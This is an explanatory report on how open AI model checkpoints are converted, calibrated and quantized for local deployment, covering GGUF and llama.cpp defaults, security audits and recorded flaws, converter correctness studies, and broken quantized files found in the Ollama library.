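# Checking the tools that convert and compress AI models for deployment

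## What happens to a model between release and use

Developers release an open AI model as a checkpoint, which is one or more files containing the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), usually at 16 bits each. People who run the model on their own machines typically load a smaller file that someone made from the checkpoint, first by rewriting it in another format (conversion) and then by storing each weight with fewer bits (quantization). The software between the checkpoint and the running model is called the compression toolchain, and it can include a converter, a calibration tool, a quantizer, a packager and a compiler. A mistake or an alteration anywhere in the toolchain reaches the user even when the checkpoint is sound.

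A model's developer often has no part in this work. According to *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026), one party releases the weights and another usually publishes the compressed file. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) traced 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main public registry for model files, and found that a new layer of intermediaries had formed between developers and users. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, the largest share of downloads (16.4%) went to lmstudio-community, a group that republishes other developers' models in quantized form. DeepSeek, the most downloaded original developer, had 9.6%. Downloads are only a rough guide to use. Automated pipelines inflate them, according to *The ATOM Report* (2026), and a large deployment that copies a model once to its own servers may count as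 a single download.

A popular model usually has several compressed versions, and a user who picks "the 4-bit version" is picking one publisher's version of it. *EvoCache* (Wang and Buyya, 2026) examined the 1,000 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories that offer files in GGUF, the single-file format of llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models locally. Of the 100 most popular models in that set, 61 came from two or more publishers, with a median of three. The paper also compared 738 groups in which different publishers offered the same model at the same nominal compression. In 724 of them, no two publishers had an identical file.

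### From checkpoint to running system

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is a chat model with roughly 7 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba. A Hugging Face publisher called bartowski offers a repository of compressed versions. According to Liu and Tsai, it contains a full-precision GGUF file, the calibration statistics, several quantized files, and a model card that names the llama.cpp release used to make them. Many publishers disclose less, so this repository is a good example to follow.

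| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Who usually does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Training | Checkpoint, tokenizer, configuration | Developer |
| Conversion | Checkpoint and its companion files | One GGUF file at 16 bits | Volunteer or company that republishes models; sometimes the developer or the deployer |
| Calibration (optional) | The 16-bit file and a sample of text | Importance matrix | Same party as conversion |
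| Quantization | The 16-bit file, a recipe, the importance matrix | Weights at fewer bits | Same party, or a registry's hosted service |
| Packaging | Weights, tokenizer, chat template, descriptive fields | The file that users download | Same party; the registry hosts it |
| Compilation | Source code of the running program, or a converted model | Machine code for one kind of processor | Maker of the program, cloud host or deployer |

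Conversion changes a model's file format but, in principle, not the model itself. A checkpoint arrives as a folder of files. The one for Llama 3.1 8B, listed as an example on the page for llama.cpp's *quantize* tool, has four files of weights plus separate files for the configuration and the tokenizer. The converter combines these into a single GGUF file. The GGUF specification, which comes from ggml, the library underneath llama.cpp, sets standard names for each block of weights and allows a converter to rearrange weights within a block for speed. For some architectures, the specification includes the rearranging code. A mistake in this step would put weights in the wrong positions without changing their values.

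The next step, calibration, is optional. llama.cpp's calibration tool runs the model on a file of sample text and records an importance matrix, a set of statistics the quantizer uses to determine which rounding errors matter most. The developers "highly recommend" using one, but whoever runs the tool chooses the text. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, presents the matrix in its guide as a remedy for users who find larger quantization errors than they expected.

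The quantizer then rewrites the weights according to a recipe that lists the number format for each part of the model. Users see only a label such as Q4_K_M, which stands for a preset mixture that gives most weights about four bits and some parts more. Qwen gives its users the commands to convert and quantize models themselves. People who don't want to install the tools can use GGUF-my-repo, a service hosted on Hugging Face. According to the llama.cpp project, the service updates from llama.cpp's main code every six hours, so two people who submit the same model a day apart may have it quantized by different versions of the quantizer.

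Packaging is largely part of conversion, since the converter writes the non-weight components into the GGUF file and the quantizer carries them over. These components are listed separately because they affect the model's behaviour without changing its weights. The tokenizer splits text into the units that the model processes. ggml cautions that the version built into a GGUF file may be less accurate than the original. The chat template is a short script that turns a conversation into one string, with markers where each speaker's turn begins and ends. A wrong template can make a good model look broken. NobodyWho's *whats in a gguf* explains that the script also handles the format of tool descriptions, tool calls and reasoning blocks.

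The same file has optional descriptive fields, including the name of the person who quantized the model and the address of the source model. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of popular Hugging Face models, also found no single official flag in the registry for whether a model is quantized, and had to infer this from names and tags.

Compilation, the last step, takes two different forms. A GGUF file contains no description of the model's computation, so llama.cpp has to supply its own implementation of each architecture. Llama.cpp itself is compiled for the laptop or server, and it then loads the model file as data. In the other form, the converter also translates the computation, usually into ONNX, a common interchange format for neural networks. *Interoperability in Deep Learning* (Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues, 2024) divides this kind of converter's work into five stages: loading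 the model as a graph of operations, replacing each operation with its ONNX equivalent, optimizing the graph, exporting the result, and running checks on it. The replacement is not always one for one. For example, a PyTorch operation that finds the largest value in each row becomes two operations in ONNX. Other software then optimizes the converted graph for the target hardware.

A deployer (the person or organisation that puts the model into use) may take part in all of this or none of it. Someone who downloads bartowski's file does only the loading. A company that hosts the model in the cloud can do every step after release on its own servers, and its customers receive answers but no files.

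### What rounding does to a weight

Quantization is the one step in the chain that discards information on purpose. The quantizer picks a scale for a small block of weights, divides each weight by the scale, and rounds the result to a whole number, the code. The file keeps the codes and the scale. To run the model, the program multiplies them back together, so that each restored weight is approximately scale times code. With a scale of 0.1, four weights come out as follows:

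| Original weight | Weight ÷ 0.1 | Code | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| -0.50 | -5.0 | -5 | -0.50 | 0 |
| 0.31 | 3.1 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.70 | 0 |

Any other weight between 0.05 and 0.15 would also have become code 1. The compressed file doesn't record the original value, so nobody can reverse the compression and compare the result with the checkpoint. A checker who wants to know where a file came from has to repeat the compression from the stated inputs and compare the outputs (re-derivation).

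Both the scale and the codes depend on how the quantizer measures error. Liu and Tsai explain that llama.cpp's finer formats, the k-quants, search for the scale that gives the smallest total error in a block, and that the importance matrix, if there is one, weights the errors. At a scale of 0.11, the codes for the four weights above would be 1, -5, 3 and 6. The sum of the squared errors is 0.0005 at a scale of 0.1 and 0.0046 at 0.11, so an unweighted search would choose 0.1. If the calibration text makes the first weight's error count twenty times as much as the others, the sums become 0.0081 at 0.1 and 0.0065 at 0.11, so 0.11 is the better of the two scales. The last weight is then stored as 6 and restored as 0.66. Different calibration text can therefore change the file without anyone making a mistake.

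Wang and Buyya compared 42 pairs of GGUF files. The files in each pair came from two publishers but contained the same model with the same type of quantization. In 19 pairs, at least 90% of the data chunks were identical, so whole files can differ because of little more than the order of their descriptive fields. In the other 23 pairs, the publishers had used different calibration text, or only one had used an importance matrix. Nearly every one-megabyte chunk could differ in these pairs, but in the typical pair 81% of the comparable bytes were still equal. All of the models had about a billion weights or fewer, so the exact proportions may not hold for larger ones.

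Lowering the precision makes the model smaller. Seven billion weights take 14 GB at 16 bits each (7 billion × 16 ÷ 8 bits per byte) and about 4.2 GB at 4.8 bits, which fits in the memory of an ordinary laptop. The figure is 4.8 rather than 4 because the scales also take up space and the Q4_K_M preset keeps some parts of the model at higher precision. An older edition of llama.cpp's *quantize* page lists Q4_K_M at 4.84 bits per weight for the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, and the current page lists it at 4.89 for Llama 3.1 8B. The current page also compares 32.1 GB with 4.9 GB for the newer model, but the larger figure is for 32-bit weights, so the saving looks about twice as large as it is for a 16-bit checkpoint. Compression can also speed up text generation. In the project's own test, the compressed Llama 3.1 8B produced about 72 tokens (units of text) per second, compared with 29 for the 16-bit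 version, though it read prompts slightly more slowly.

### The toolchain as a trusted component

Security engineers call a component "trusted" if its failure can break a guarantee without any other part detecting it, whether or not the component deserves that trust. Converters and quantizers fit this definition well. When a developer thoroughly tests a checkpoint and publishes the results, those results apply to the compressed file only if every program used to produce it from the checkpoint worked correctly. llama.cpp will load a file with subtly wrong weights just as it loads a correct one.

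The classic argument about such components comes from *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), the Turing Award lecture by Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix. His example was a compiler, the program that turns readable source code into machine code. Thompson described one with two hidden alterations. Whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a password known to the attacker, and whenever it compiled a new copy of itself, it put both alterations back in. Once this compiler was in use, the attacker could delete every trace from the source code, and even a careful reader of that code would find nothing. Thompson concluded that no amount of scrutiny of source code protects against an untrusted tool, and he added that he could have picked any program that handles other programs. Quantizers do not produce quantizers, so the self-copying half of his example has no direct counterpart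 here, but the other half largely applies. Inspecting a checkpoint, like inspecting source code, does not reveal what the tool produced from it.

### Three ways to fail, and two questions

A conversion tool may have faults. Jajal and colleagues studied 200 closed issue reports about two converters to ONNX, one for PyTorch models and one for TensorFlow models. About three quarters of the defects were in the stage that replaces operations with their equivalents. In a third of the reported failures, the model converted without an error but then behaved incorrectly, which is worse for a deployer than a crash because it can go unnoticed. These are shares of reported problems, so they do not measure how likely any one conversion is to fail. The researchers also surveyed engineers. Of the 54 who answered a question about problems with ONNX models, 32 said they commonly ran into them, and 19 of those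 32 had seen differences in performance between the original and the converted model.

A tool can also work as designed while the person running it chooses an unsuitable setting. The quantizer in llama.cpp has an option to compress a model that has already been compressed, with a warning that this can "severely reduce quality" compared with starting from 16 or 32 bits. Rounding a weight twice can leave it further from its original value than rounding it once. For example, compressing at a scale of 0.1 rounds a weight of 0.14 to 0.1. Compressing that result at a coarser scale of 0.25 rounds it to zero, whereas rounding the original 0.14 at that scale would give 0.25, which is closer.

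The remaining possibility is that someone alters the model deliberately, which Liu and Tsai say can happen in several ways. The party that quantizes the model can publish something other than the quantizer's actual output, or run the quantizer correctly but with an importance matrix chosen to serve its own ends. Somebody can also prepare the 16-bit weights so that quantizing them correctly produces a harmful model, an attack that earlier researchers had described. For GGUF files these opportunities overlap, because the party that quantized the model usually also supplied the 16-bit conversion, the importance matrix, the tokenizer and the template.

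These failures can look the same to the user. Thompson said that the change he made to his own compiler would be called a bug if it were accidental, but was a Trojan horse because it was deliberate. The cause matters because a faulty tool needs repair, a bad setting needs a second run, and sabotage makes everything else from the same source suspect. But inspecting the compressed file may not be enough to identify the cause.

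A checker therefore does better to ask first whether this file came from those weights and whether it works as intended, since neither question depends on anyone's motives. A digital signature does not settle the first question. Liu and Tsai point out that a signature on the compressed file proves who published it, but that a dishonest publisher can validly sign an altered file.

Verifying a file's origin and testing its behavior are separate checks, and passing one doesn't guarantee passing the other. A file quantized twice may have a perfectly documented origin and still perform badly. The stated origin will also be accurate if someone prepared the original weights so that quantizing them causes harmful behavior. Conversely, a publisher could substitute a different model that does well on every test the deployer thinks to run. Testing for equivalence also requires a standard. Rounding guarantees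 that a 4-bit model will differ from its checkpoint somewhere, so testers have to decide beforehand how large a difference is acceptable, and on which tasks.

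## Which conversion and compression tools have been audited

In a security audit, outside specialists examine a project's code for a fixed time and report the flaws they find. The table covers nine widely used conversion and compression tools, of which only safetensors has a confirmed public audit. That 2023 audit concerns a library for storing weights, with a small converter attached. The last row adds a tenth tool, ExecuTorch, because it has also had an audit.

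"None found" means a search turned up no public audit. A private one may exist, or a public one that the search missed. "Not checked" means there was no search, so the entry is not evidence for or against the existence of an audit.

| Tool | What it does | Independent audit | Date | Scope | Published security policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safetensors | Stores weights; includes a utility that converts PyTorch files | Yes, by Trail of Bits | March 2023; review of fixes in April | One version of the library, its Python code and the utility | Not checked |
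| llama.cpp and its GGUF library | Converts, quantizes and runs models | None found | – | – | Yes; narrowed in January 2026 |
| ONNX and its exporters | Common interchange format, and the converters that write it | Not checked | – | – | Not checked |
| Hugging Face Transformers conversion scripts | Rewrite developers' checkpoints for the Transformers library | Not checked | – | – | Not checked |
| bitsandbytes | Quantizes PyTorch models | Not checked | – | – | Not checked |
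| llm-compressor | Quantizes models for vLLM, a program for serving them | Not checked | – | – | Not checked |
| NVIDIA's optimizer | Quantizes models for NVIDIA hardware | Not checked | – | – | Not checked |
| LiteRT | Google's converter and runtime for phones | Not checked | – | – | Not checked |
| Core ML Tools | Converts models for Apple devices | Not checked | – | – | Not checked |
| ExecuTorch | PyTorch's converter, quantizer and runtime for small devices | Yes, by Trail of Bits | Not checked | Limited part of the project | Not checked |

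According to OSTIF, a nonprofit that organises audits of open-source software, the ExecuTorch audit was limited in size and focus, and the auditors mainly found flaws in how the code checks incoming data. They thought the project would benefit from a complete review of its components.

Some of the unchecked tools may have been reviewed in a larger programme. Korczynski and Korczynski, of the security firm Ada Logics, describe an effort from late 2024 to audit 25 open-source AI projects, ranging from training and deployment platforms to agents. Audits of related software, such as Trail of Bits' *Auditing Gradio 5, Hugging Face's ML GUI framework* (2024), do not count, because Gradio is a library for building web interfaces and does not convert models.

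### The 2023 review of safetensors

PyTorch, the most common framework for training models, traditionally saved weights with pickle, a Python storage method that can run code hidden in a file when someone opens it. Hugging Face created safetensors, a replacement format that stores only numbers and a short header describing them.

Sources differ slightly on who commissioned the audit. The auditors' report, *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023), names the nonprofit research group EleutherAI as the client. The joint announcement, EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, says Hugging Face ordered the audit in close collaboration with EleutherAI and the company Stability AI.

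Two consultants from the security firm Trail of Bits spent the week of 20 March 2023 reviewing one version of the code. They wanted to know whether an attacker could use the library to run code or cause a crash, and whether it checked its input properly. They also looked at how well the project's tests covered malformed files, and whether the format's specification was clear enough for two programs to read the same file the same way.

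The auditors reported ten findings on the safetensors library, three of medium severity and none of high severity. Most notably, the library accepted a file with extra data after the last block of weights. Someone could therefore build a file that was valid in two formats, and two programs could load different models from it. In a related finding, the library rejected headers that contained the same name twice, but other programs that read the format accepted them and could use different entries. Both problems matter for conversion because a checker could inspect one model while the converter read another.

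Another finding was that the utility for converting PyTorch files to safetensors opened the original files with pickle and no restrictions, so a malicious checkpoint could run code on the machine doing the conversion. The documentation was correct that nobody could put code into the resulting safetensors file, but it contained no warning about the conversion itself. Dahlgren and colleagues left the severity "undetermined" because they did not know whether Hugging Face ran the script on its own servers. Researchers later found that outsiders could hijack a hosted conversion service.

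In April 2023 the auditors reviewed Hugging Face's fixes and counted nine of the ten findings as resolved. Hugging Face had also fixed the tenth, a minor finding about empty blocks of weights, but reversed the fix because PyTorch and other libraries produce such blocks legitimately. It resolved two of the nine by changing only the documentation. It also added a warning and a confirmation prompt to the conversion utility, although the auditors had suggested a stronger long-term remedy of restricting what the utility would load or removing it.

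The joint announcement said the audit had found no critical flaw that would let an attacker run code. Its list of important findings did not mention the conversion utility. Someone who read only the announcement would have learned that safetensors files were safe to open, but not that converting a stranger's checkpoint to safetensors could be dangerous.

A search found no later audit of safetensors. Trail of Bits' catalogue, which includes work from as recently as September 2026, dates *SafeTensors* (2023) to March 2023. In April 2026 the project moved to the PyTorch Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. Hugging Face's announcement, *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), mentions no new audit but describes plans for formal support of several quantized formats. Anyone who relies on the audit for compressed models is using a review done three years before those plans.

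### Recorded flaws in llama.cpp

llama.cpp has no known commissioned audit, but independent researchers have examined it often. Their findings usually receive a CVE number, an identifier in a public catalogue of software flaws. OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes an arithmetic error in the code that reads GGUF files. The error could make the program read or write memory outside the area it had reserved. The entry rates the flaw 8.9 out of 10 and assumes that every version before the fix (commit 26a48ad, July 2025) has it. The faulty code is in the ggml library, so any other program with its own copy of that library needed the fix too. Debian's *CVE-2025-53630* lists ggml and llama.cpp as separate packages and marks both as fixed.

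Similar flaws have turned up in the same code for years. According to Willison's *GGML GGUF File Format Vulnerabilities*, a researcher reported several memory errors in the GGUF parser on 23 January 2024, and fixes followed six days later. In May 2026, a post to the public oss-security mailing list, *Security Advisory* (2026), reported more flaws in both the C++ and Python parsers. The severity ratings, which go up to "critical", are the reporter's own.

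*Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, by the security company Cyera, described ten flaws in llama.cpp. Some arose because the code did not check the sizes in a GGUF header against the actual length of the data. Trail of Bits had found a similar problem in safetensors in 2023. The two flaws with the highest scores (9.2) were in llama.cpp's server program, according to eSecurity Planet's *DEF CON 34*. These matter more to people who serve models over a network than to people who convert them.

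OSV's *CVE-2025-52566* (2025) describes a memory overflow in the tokenizer code, which the project fixed in build b5721. Any of these flaws can matter to whoever quantizes a model as well as to the user, since llama.cpp's quantizer takes GGUF files as input and those files may come from an unknown source.

Severity scores need to be read with care. OSV's *CVE-2026-52131* (2026), published in September, describes a failed internal check in the GGUF reader in build b5693 and earlier. Such a failure normally stops the program, but the entry scores the flaw as a serious risk to confidentiality and no risk to availability, which looks backwards. The affected builds were also more than a year old by then, since the later build b5721 had appeared by June 2025.

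The number of recorded flaws is weak evidence of how llama.cpp compares with other tools. Popular software attracts more researchers, and a tool with no recorded flaws may have had fewer people looking at it. The count also depends on what a project accepts as a vulnerability. A copy of llama.cpp's *SECURITY.md* in the Debian archive lists the topics on which people should report flaws privately, though the procedure may have changed since. An older text, llama.cpp's *Security Policy*, includes guidance on untrusted models and inputs. In January 2026 the project merged a change by the contributor ngxson (2026), *security*, whose stated aim was to "narrow down the scope of what we consider a vulnerability".

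The table does not cover the Transformers conversion scripts, which need their own search for advisories. Some of them read checkpoints made by other people, so it makes sense to check first whether they open pickle files without restrictions, as the safetensors utility did.

### Why a security audit does not show that the output is correct

Security auditors mainly ask what a hostile file can do to the machine, but a deployer also needs to know what the tool does to an ordinary model. A converter that swapped two blocks of weights of the same size could produce a model that outputs nonsense. A security auditor might still find nothing to report, because the converter stays within its memory, runs no foreign code and writes a valid file. Conversely, a version of llama.cpp with the 2025 parser flaw could have handled every non-malicious file correctly.

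Dahlgren and colleagues tested one kind of correctness by saving random data with safetensors, loading it again, and checking that nothing had changed. This is a good test for a storage format, which should return exactly what went in, but their published Python example used only whole numbers, while model weights are normally fractions. No such test exists for a quantizer, because its output is supposed to differ from its input.

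The safetensors library also accepted values such as infinity and "not a number" without checking them. The auditors classed this as informational, and Hugging Face responded by documenting the behaviour. That is reasonable for a library meant to store whatever it receives, but it means a file can pass every safetensors check and still contain a broken model.

Audits also have time limits, and Trail of Bits warns readers of its report not to treat the findings as a comprehensive list of flaws, even security flaws, in the code.

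### What the ONNX studies found

The most detailed evidence on correctness comes from bug reports and experiments on ONNX converters. Jajal and colleagues traced about three quarters of their 200 reported failures to the stage that replaces operations. Of the 65 failures (33%) that produced a wrong model, they attributed 30 to type problems, such as a converter mishandling an operation or the kind of number it works on. Another 13 came from errors in the converter's logic, and 11 from mistakes about the dimensions of the data.

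The survey's 92 respondents were about 4% of the engineers invited. Sixteen described how they dealt with ONNX problems in enough detail to classify. Seven asked other users for help, three changed versions, and only five tested the converted model by running it. Sixteen volunteers can't show how common testing is across the profession, and some may have tested without mentioning it. Still, a fault that raises no error is likely to go unnoticed unless someone runs the model.

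Changing ONNX versions may not help much. Jajal and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.34, where 1 is perfect) between the size of updates to the ONNX specification and the number of reported defects.

The researchers then tested the converters directly on 1,761 real models that had both a PyTorch and a TensorFlow version, and on 3,544 artificial models from a program that assembles random but valid networks. They converted each model, ran the original and converted versions on the same inputs, and flagged a mismatch if any output number differed by more than 0.0000001.

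| | Conversions attempted | Reached the comparison | Mismatches | Share of those compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real models | 3,522 | 2,593 | 20 | 0.8% |
| Artificial models | 3,544 | 1,244 | 320 | 26% |

The paper reports that 9% of the artificial models gave different results, a share of all 3,544 models, including those that failed to convert or load. Among the models that converted and loaded, the share was about one in four.

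Unusual sequences of operations seem to explain the gap. Of the 320 mismatched artificial models, 312 contained a sequence that never appeared in a correctly converted one, and the converters' own test suites included very few of the sequences found in mismatched models. Individual operations did not predict failure. The researchers did not test the suspect sequences in isolation, so this is a correlation, but it suggests that a familiar architecture is safer to convert than a new one.

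However, Jajal and colleagues used a very strict threshold for a mismatch. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (Rane, 2026) found differences of up to 0.0045 between original and converted models that changed no decisions. The largest difference was 45,000 times the threshold. A mismatch in the experiment by Jajal and colleagues therefore shows that a conversion was inexact, but not that a user would notice.

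### Newer ways to test converters

Rane, an independent researcher, compared models' decisions rather than their raw numbers. He converted four image classifiers and one text sentiment classifier using ExecuTorch, LiteRT, ONNX Runtime (a program that runs ONNX models) and NVIDIA's TensorRT, and ran the original and converted models on 7,854 images or 1,938 sentences. All 34 conversions that kept full 32-bit precision reproduced every decision. This is good evidence that current converters can handle ordinary models correctly, at least of these kinds. The study is a preprint, and neither it nor the work by Jajal and colleagues tested llama.cpp.

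Quantization to 8 bits was much less predictable. On two of the image models, every tool's documented method reduced accuracy, by 2.6 to 84 percentage points. An ordinary accuracy test would reveal these losses. On the other two, four conversions kept accuracy within one percentage point of the original but changed 2.4% to 4.1% of the decisions. In the conversion that changed the most decisions, quantization corrected 102 of the original model's errors and introduced 114 new ones, so accuracy fell by only 0.15 percentage points.

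The calibration images, as well as the converter, contributed to those changes. When Rane repeated that quantization with a different set of calibration images, the two compressed versions disagreed on 3.4% of the test images. A tester who finds a difference of this size cannot attribute it to the converter without trying another set of calibration images.

Rane also proposed a test that needs only 200 images. Before converting a model, he selected the images on which the scores for its first and second choices were closest. He flagged a converted model if it changed its answer on any of them. The test caught all 40 conversions of image models that changed at least 0.5% of decisions, and it raised no false alarms on the exact conversions. Using 200 random images caught 38 of the 40, so the selected images were only slightly better for detection. They were more useful for ranking converted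 models by how much they had changed.

He came across five defects in the tools. In two of them, the export finished without an error, but the resulting file failed to load. A successful export therefore does not guarantee a working file, and broken files can reach the public. The title of *Broken on Arrival* (2026) suggests that this happens with quantized models in public registries. One LiteRT method can also cause errors, although it is not defective. It returns its answers as codes, and a program that does not multiply them by the scale will read the wrong numbers.

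Other researchers generate test models automatically. *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2025) targets the software that rearranges a model's operations to make it run faster. Its tool, OATEST, collects patterns from the tests that come with ONNX Runtime and the compiler TVM, and uses them to build new test models. This is sensible because random generation can take a long time to produce an arrangement that triggers a particular optimization. *Demystifying Deep Learning Compiler Frontend Bugs* (2026) is an empirical study of faults in compiler front ends, which read in models from other frameworks and so do a job much like a converter's.

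### How comparing outputs locates a fault

A difference in the final answer shows that something went wrong but not where, so the first step is to compare the model after each stage of the toolchain. For a GGUF file, this means comparing the checkpoint with the 16-bit conversion, and then the 16-bit conversion with the quantized file. The first pair should agree almost exactly, so a large difference there points to the converter. Differences in the second pair include ordinary rounding.

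Within a stage, the tester can compare the two models layer by layer on the same input. Mu et al. (2025), in *Improving Deep Learning Framework Testing with Model-Level Metamorphic Testing*, use the largest difference between any two corresponding numbers. If one layer gives 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 in the original and 1.0, 2.1 and 2.7 in the other version, the distance is 0.3. Mu et al. apply this to the frameworks that run models, but the same measurement works for a conversion. With invented figures, the result might look like this:

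| After layer | Largest difference |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 |
| 2 | 0.000002 |
| 3 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.7 |

Layer 3 is the likely source of the error. Layer 4 shows a larger difference, but it received bad input and may only have passed the error on. To confirm this, the tester feeds the original model's output from layer 2 into the converted layer 3. If the result is still wrong, the fault is in layer 3. Optimization may merge several layers into one and leave nothing to compare, so it helps to repeat the test with optimization switched off. Research on automating this kind of search for converters goes back to at least 2023. Jajal and colleagues cite work by Louloudakis and colleagues, who found failures in 10 of 36 conversions between frameworks and built a tool to locate and repair them.

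This method works less well for quantization, because rounding changes every layer a little and there may be no single source of error. Rane tried restoring one type of operation at a time to full precision to see which changed decisions returned to normal. On one image model, restoring the additions repaired 55% of them, but using a different calibration sample repaired 46%, so the additions were hardly the cause. On the other three models, one type of operation stood out, but restoring it never repaired more than 61% of the changed decisions.

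When several tools can run the same model, a tester can also compare them with each other. *Deep Learning Framework Testing via Heuristic Guidance Based on Multiple Model Measurements* (2025) uses a vote among frameworks. If one returns "not a number" and the others return ordinary values, that framework is probably at fault. The vote is only reliable if the tools fail independently. In Rane's tests, ExecuTorch and LiteRT, which process models in similar ways, changed the same ResNet 50 decisions about 32 times as often as expected by chance. Part of that overlap comes from decisions so close that any rounding can change them, but two tools with a common design can still make the same error and outvote a third that is right.

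## What deployers assume about default settings

Comparing a converted model with its checkpoint takes time and some skill. A deployer who skips this and downloads a file labelled Q4_K_M, or runs a quantizer with its default settings, assumes four things: that the label determines what is in the file, that the defaults suit every model, that somebody tried the file before publishing it, and that the file contains the right tokenizer and chat template. None of these is always true. The most direct evidence comes from a test of 305 files in one public library, which found seven that did not work. At least five of the seven were exactly what the quantizer is designed to produce.

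### What the software does by default

llama.cpp's command-line quantizer has no default level of compression, so the user has to name one. In the documentation, llama.cpp's developers give an example of a run that specifies a level (Q4_K_M) and otherwise uses the default settings, which they call "naive". Such a run uses no importance matrix. Other programs can also call the quantizer directly. If they don't choose a level, they get Q5_1, an older five-bit format, according to llama.cpp's *llama-quant.cpp*, the source file that contains the quantizer.

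The quantizer requires calibration data only for some number formats. The "IQ" formats are meant for very small files, and the quantizer stops with an error if it has no importance matrix and is about to store most kinds of weights in a one-bit or two-bit IQ format, or in the three-bit IQ3_XXS. One of the error messages reads "The result will be garbage, so bailing out". Among the k-quants, the family that includes Q4_K_M, only the smallest preset, Q2_K_S, has this requirement. Users can make a Q2_K or Q3_K file without calibration data and get no warning, although Q2_K is only slightly larger than Q2_K_S, averaging 3.16 bits per weight on Llama 3.1 8B compared with 2.97.

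Ollama is a program that runs GGUF models and has its own library of ready-made ones. Its import command used to offer many compression levels, which an older edition of its documentation, *import.md*, lists down to Q3_K_S. By May 2026 Ollama listed only three, and by July it was telling users to quantize GGUF models beforehand with a tool such as the one in llama.cpp. That gives users access to the importance matrix, but only if they know to use it.

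Ollama can also run files directly from Hugging Face. If the user doesn't specify a quantization level, Hugging Face supplies Q4_K_M when the repository has it. Otherwise, it picks "one reasonable quant type", according to its guide.

| Software | Level if the user names none | Calibration data |
|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp, command line | None; the user must choose | Off by default; compulsory for Q2_K_S, IQ3_XXS and the one-bit and two-bit IQ formats |
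| llama.cpp, called by another program | Q5_1 | Same |
| Ollama's import command, May 2026 | No compression in the basic command; choices are q8_0, q4_K_S and q4_K_M | The documented command specifies only a level |
| Ollama's import of GGUF files, July 2026 | Does not quantize | Left to the separate tool |
| Hugging Face, serving a file to Ollama | Q4_K_M if available | Whatever the publisher used |

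These defaults apply only to GGUF files. Quantizers such as bitsandbytes and llm-compressor have their own settings, which a deployer has to look up separately.

### What a label determines

A label such as Q4_K_M names a procedure whose result depends on the model. Under Q4_K_M, llama.cpp gives six bits instead of four to the attention value weights and the last part of the feed-forward network in the first eighth of the layers, the last eighth, and every third layer in between. In a 32-layer model, that is 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 layers, or half. Some architectures have their own rules. For example, in a model with eight experts (sub-networks, of which only a few process each token), llama.cpp stores the attention value weights at eight bits.

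A model's shape can also change the format its weights are stored in. The k-quants divide each row of weights into groups of 256, and the quantizer has to use another format if the row does not divide evenly. *IQ2 NL IQ3 NL Test Models*, a page on Hugging Face, gives NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B v2 as an example. Many of its rows have 4,480 weights, or 17.5 groups. In a run that requested Q2_K, the quantizer switched to a fallback format for 90 of the model's 341 blocks of weights. The log shows a two-bit block becoming four-bit Q4_0. A file like this is larger than its label suggests and probably more accurate. Only the person running the quantizer sees its warning about the switch.

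An importance matrix can change which number formats a preset uses, as well as how the weights are rounded. With a matrix, the Q4_0 preset stores part of the first eighth of the layers in a slightly larger format, Q4_1. The IQ4_XS preset gives the same layers extra bits only when there is no matrix. Two files with the same label can therefore differ in their number formats even if both publishers used the same version of llama.cpp.

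Users can also override the recipe. One example in llama.cpp's documentation requests Q4_K_M, raises two kinds of weights to five bits, and removes layers 20, 21 and 22 from the model. The quantizer copies the requested preset into the output file's type field regardless of any overrides, so this file would still be labeled Q4_K_M.

A GGUF file lists the format of every block of weights, so a careful user can read the quantization recipe from the file. It is harder to tell whether the quantization was calibrated. llama.cpp's *quantize.cpp* defines metadata fields for the name of the importance matrix and the text used to compute it. If a file has neither field, whoever quantized the model probably used no matrix. The presence of the fields is weaker evidence that a matrix was used, because the tool lets users rewrite metadata. The matrix may also have covered only part of the model. If it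 has no entry for a block, the quantizer logs a message and quantizes that block without calibration, unless the format requires a matrix.

### Quality figures from one model

llama.cpp's help text shows what each level costs in quality, but the figures for quantized formats come from a single model, Llama 3 8B. The measure is perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. In the manual page that Debian distributes, Q4_0 adds 0.4685 to that model's perplexity. llama.cpp lists an increase of only 0.0217 for Q6_K. Someone who compresses a model with one billion or three billion weights sees the same numbers, although the effect on that model may be quite different.

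Developers who quantize their own models know that a preset can fail. Qwen's guide says that a particular mixture of formats sometimes does not work for a model, in which case the team does not publish it. The quantizer checks that the compressed data contains valid values, but it never runs the finished model, so it cannot detect this kind of failure.

### The test of the Ollama library

*Broken on Arrival*, a September 2026 preprint (later revised) by independent researcher Aditi Patodiya, measures how often useless files reach the public through the official Ollama library. Patodiya tested 305 files from 15 model lines, covering every version of an instruction-following, code-capable model that had a compression level in its name and took up no more than 8 GB.

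Each file first had to attempt 15 easy Python tasks from HumanEval+, a standard set of 164 programming problems with automatic tests. Patodiya chose the tasks using earlier results for 24 versions of the Qwen2.5-Coder model family. Every working version, including a three-bit version of the smallest model, had solved the same 39 tasks, and Patodiya used the first 15. A known broken file had solved none of the 15.

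Some small models write poor code at any precision, so a low score does not prove that compression broke a file. In the first version of the study, 50 files solved fewer than nine tasks. Patodiya compared them with high-precision versions of the same models and identified seven that compression may have broken. Patodiya then tested these seven on all 164 tasks and repeated the tests on a second type of hardware.

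All seven were non-functional, which is 2.3% of the library files tested. They were all low-bit versions of small models. For comparison, the study's first version also gives scores for other publishers' files of the same models:

| File in the Ollama library | Tasks solved out of 15 | Another publisher's file |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, Q2_K | 0 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, Q3_K_S | 0 | 8 (nearest level available) |
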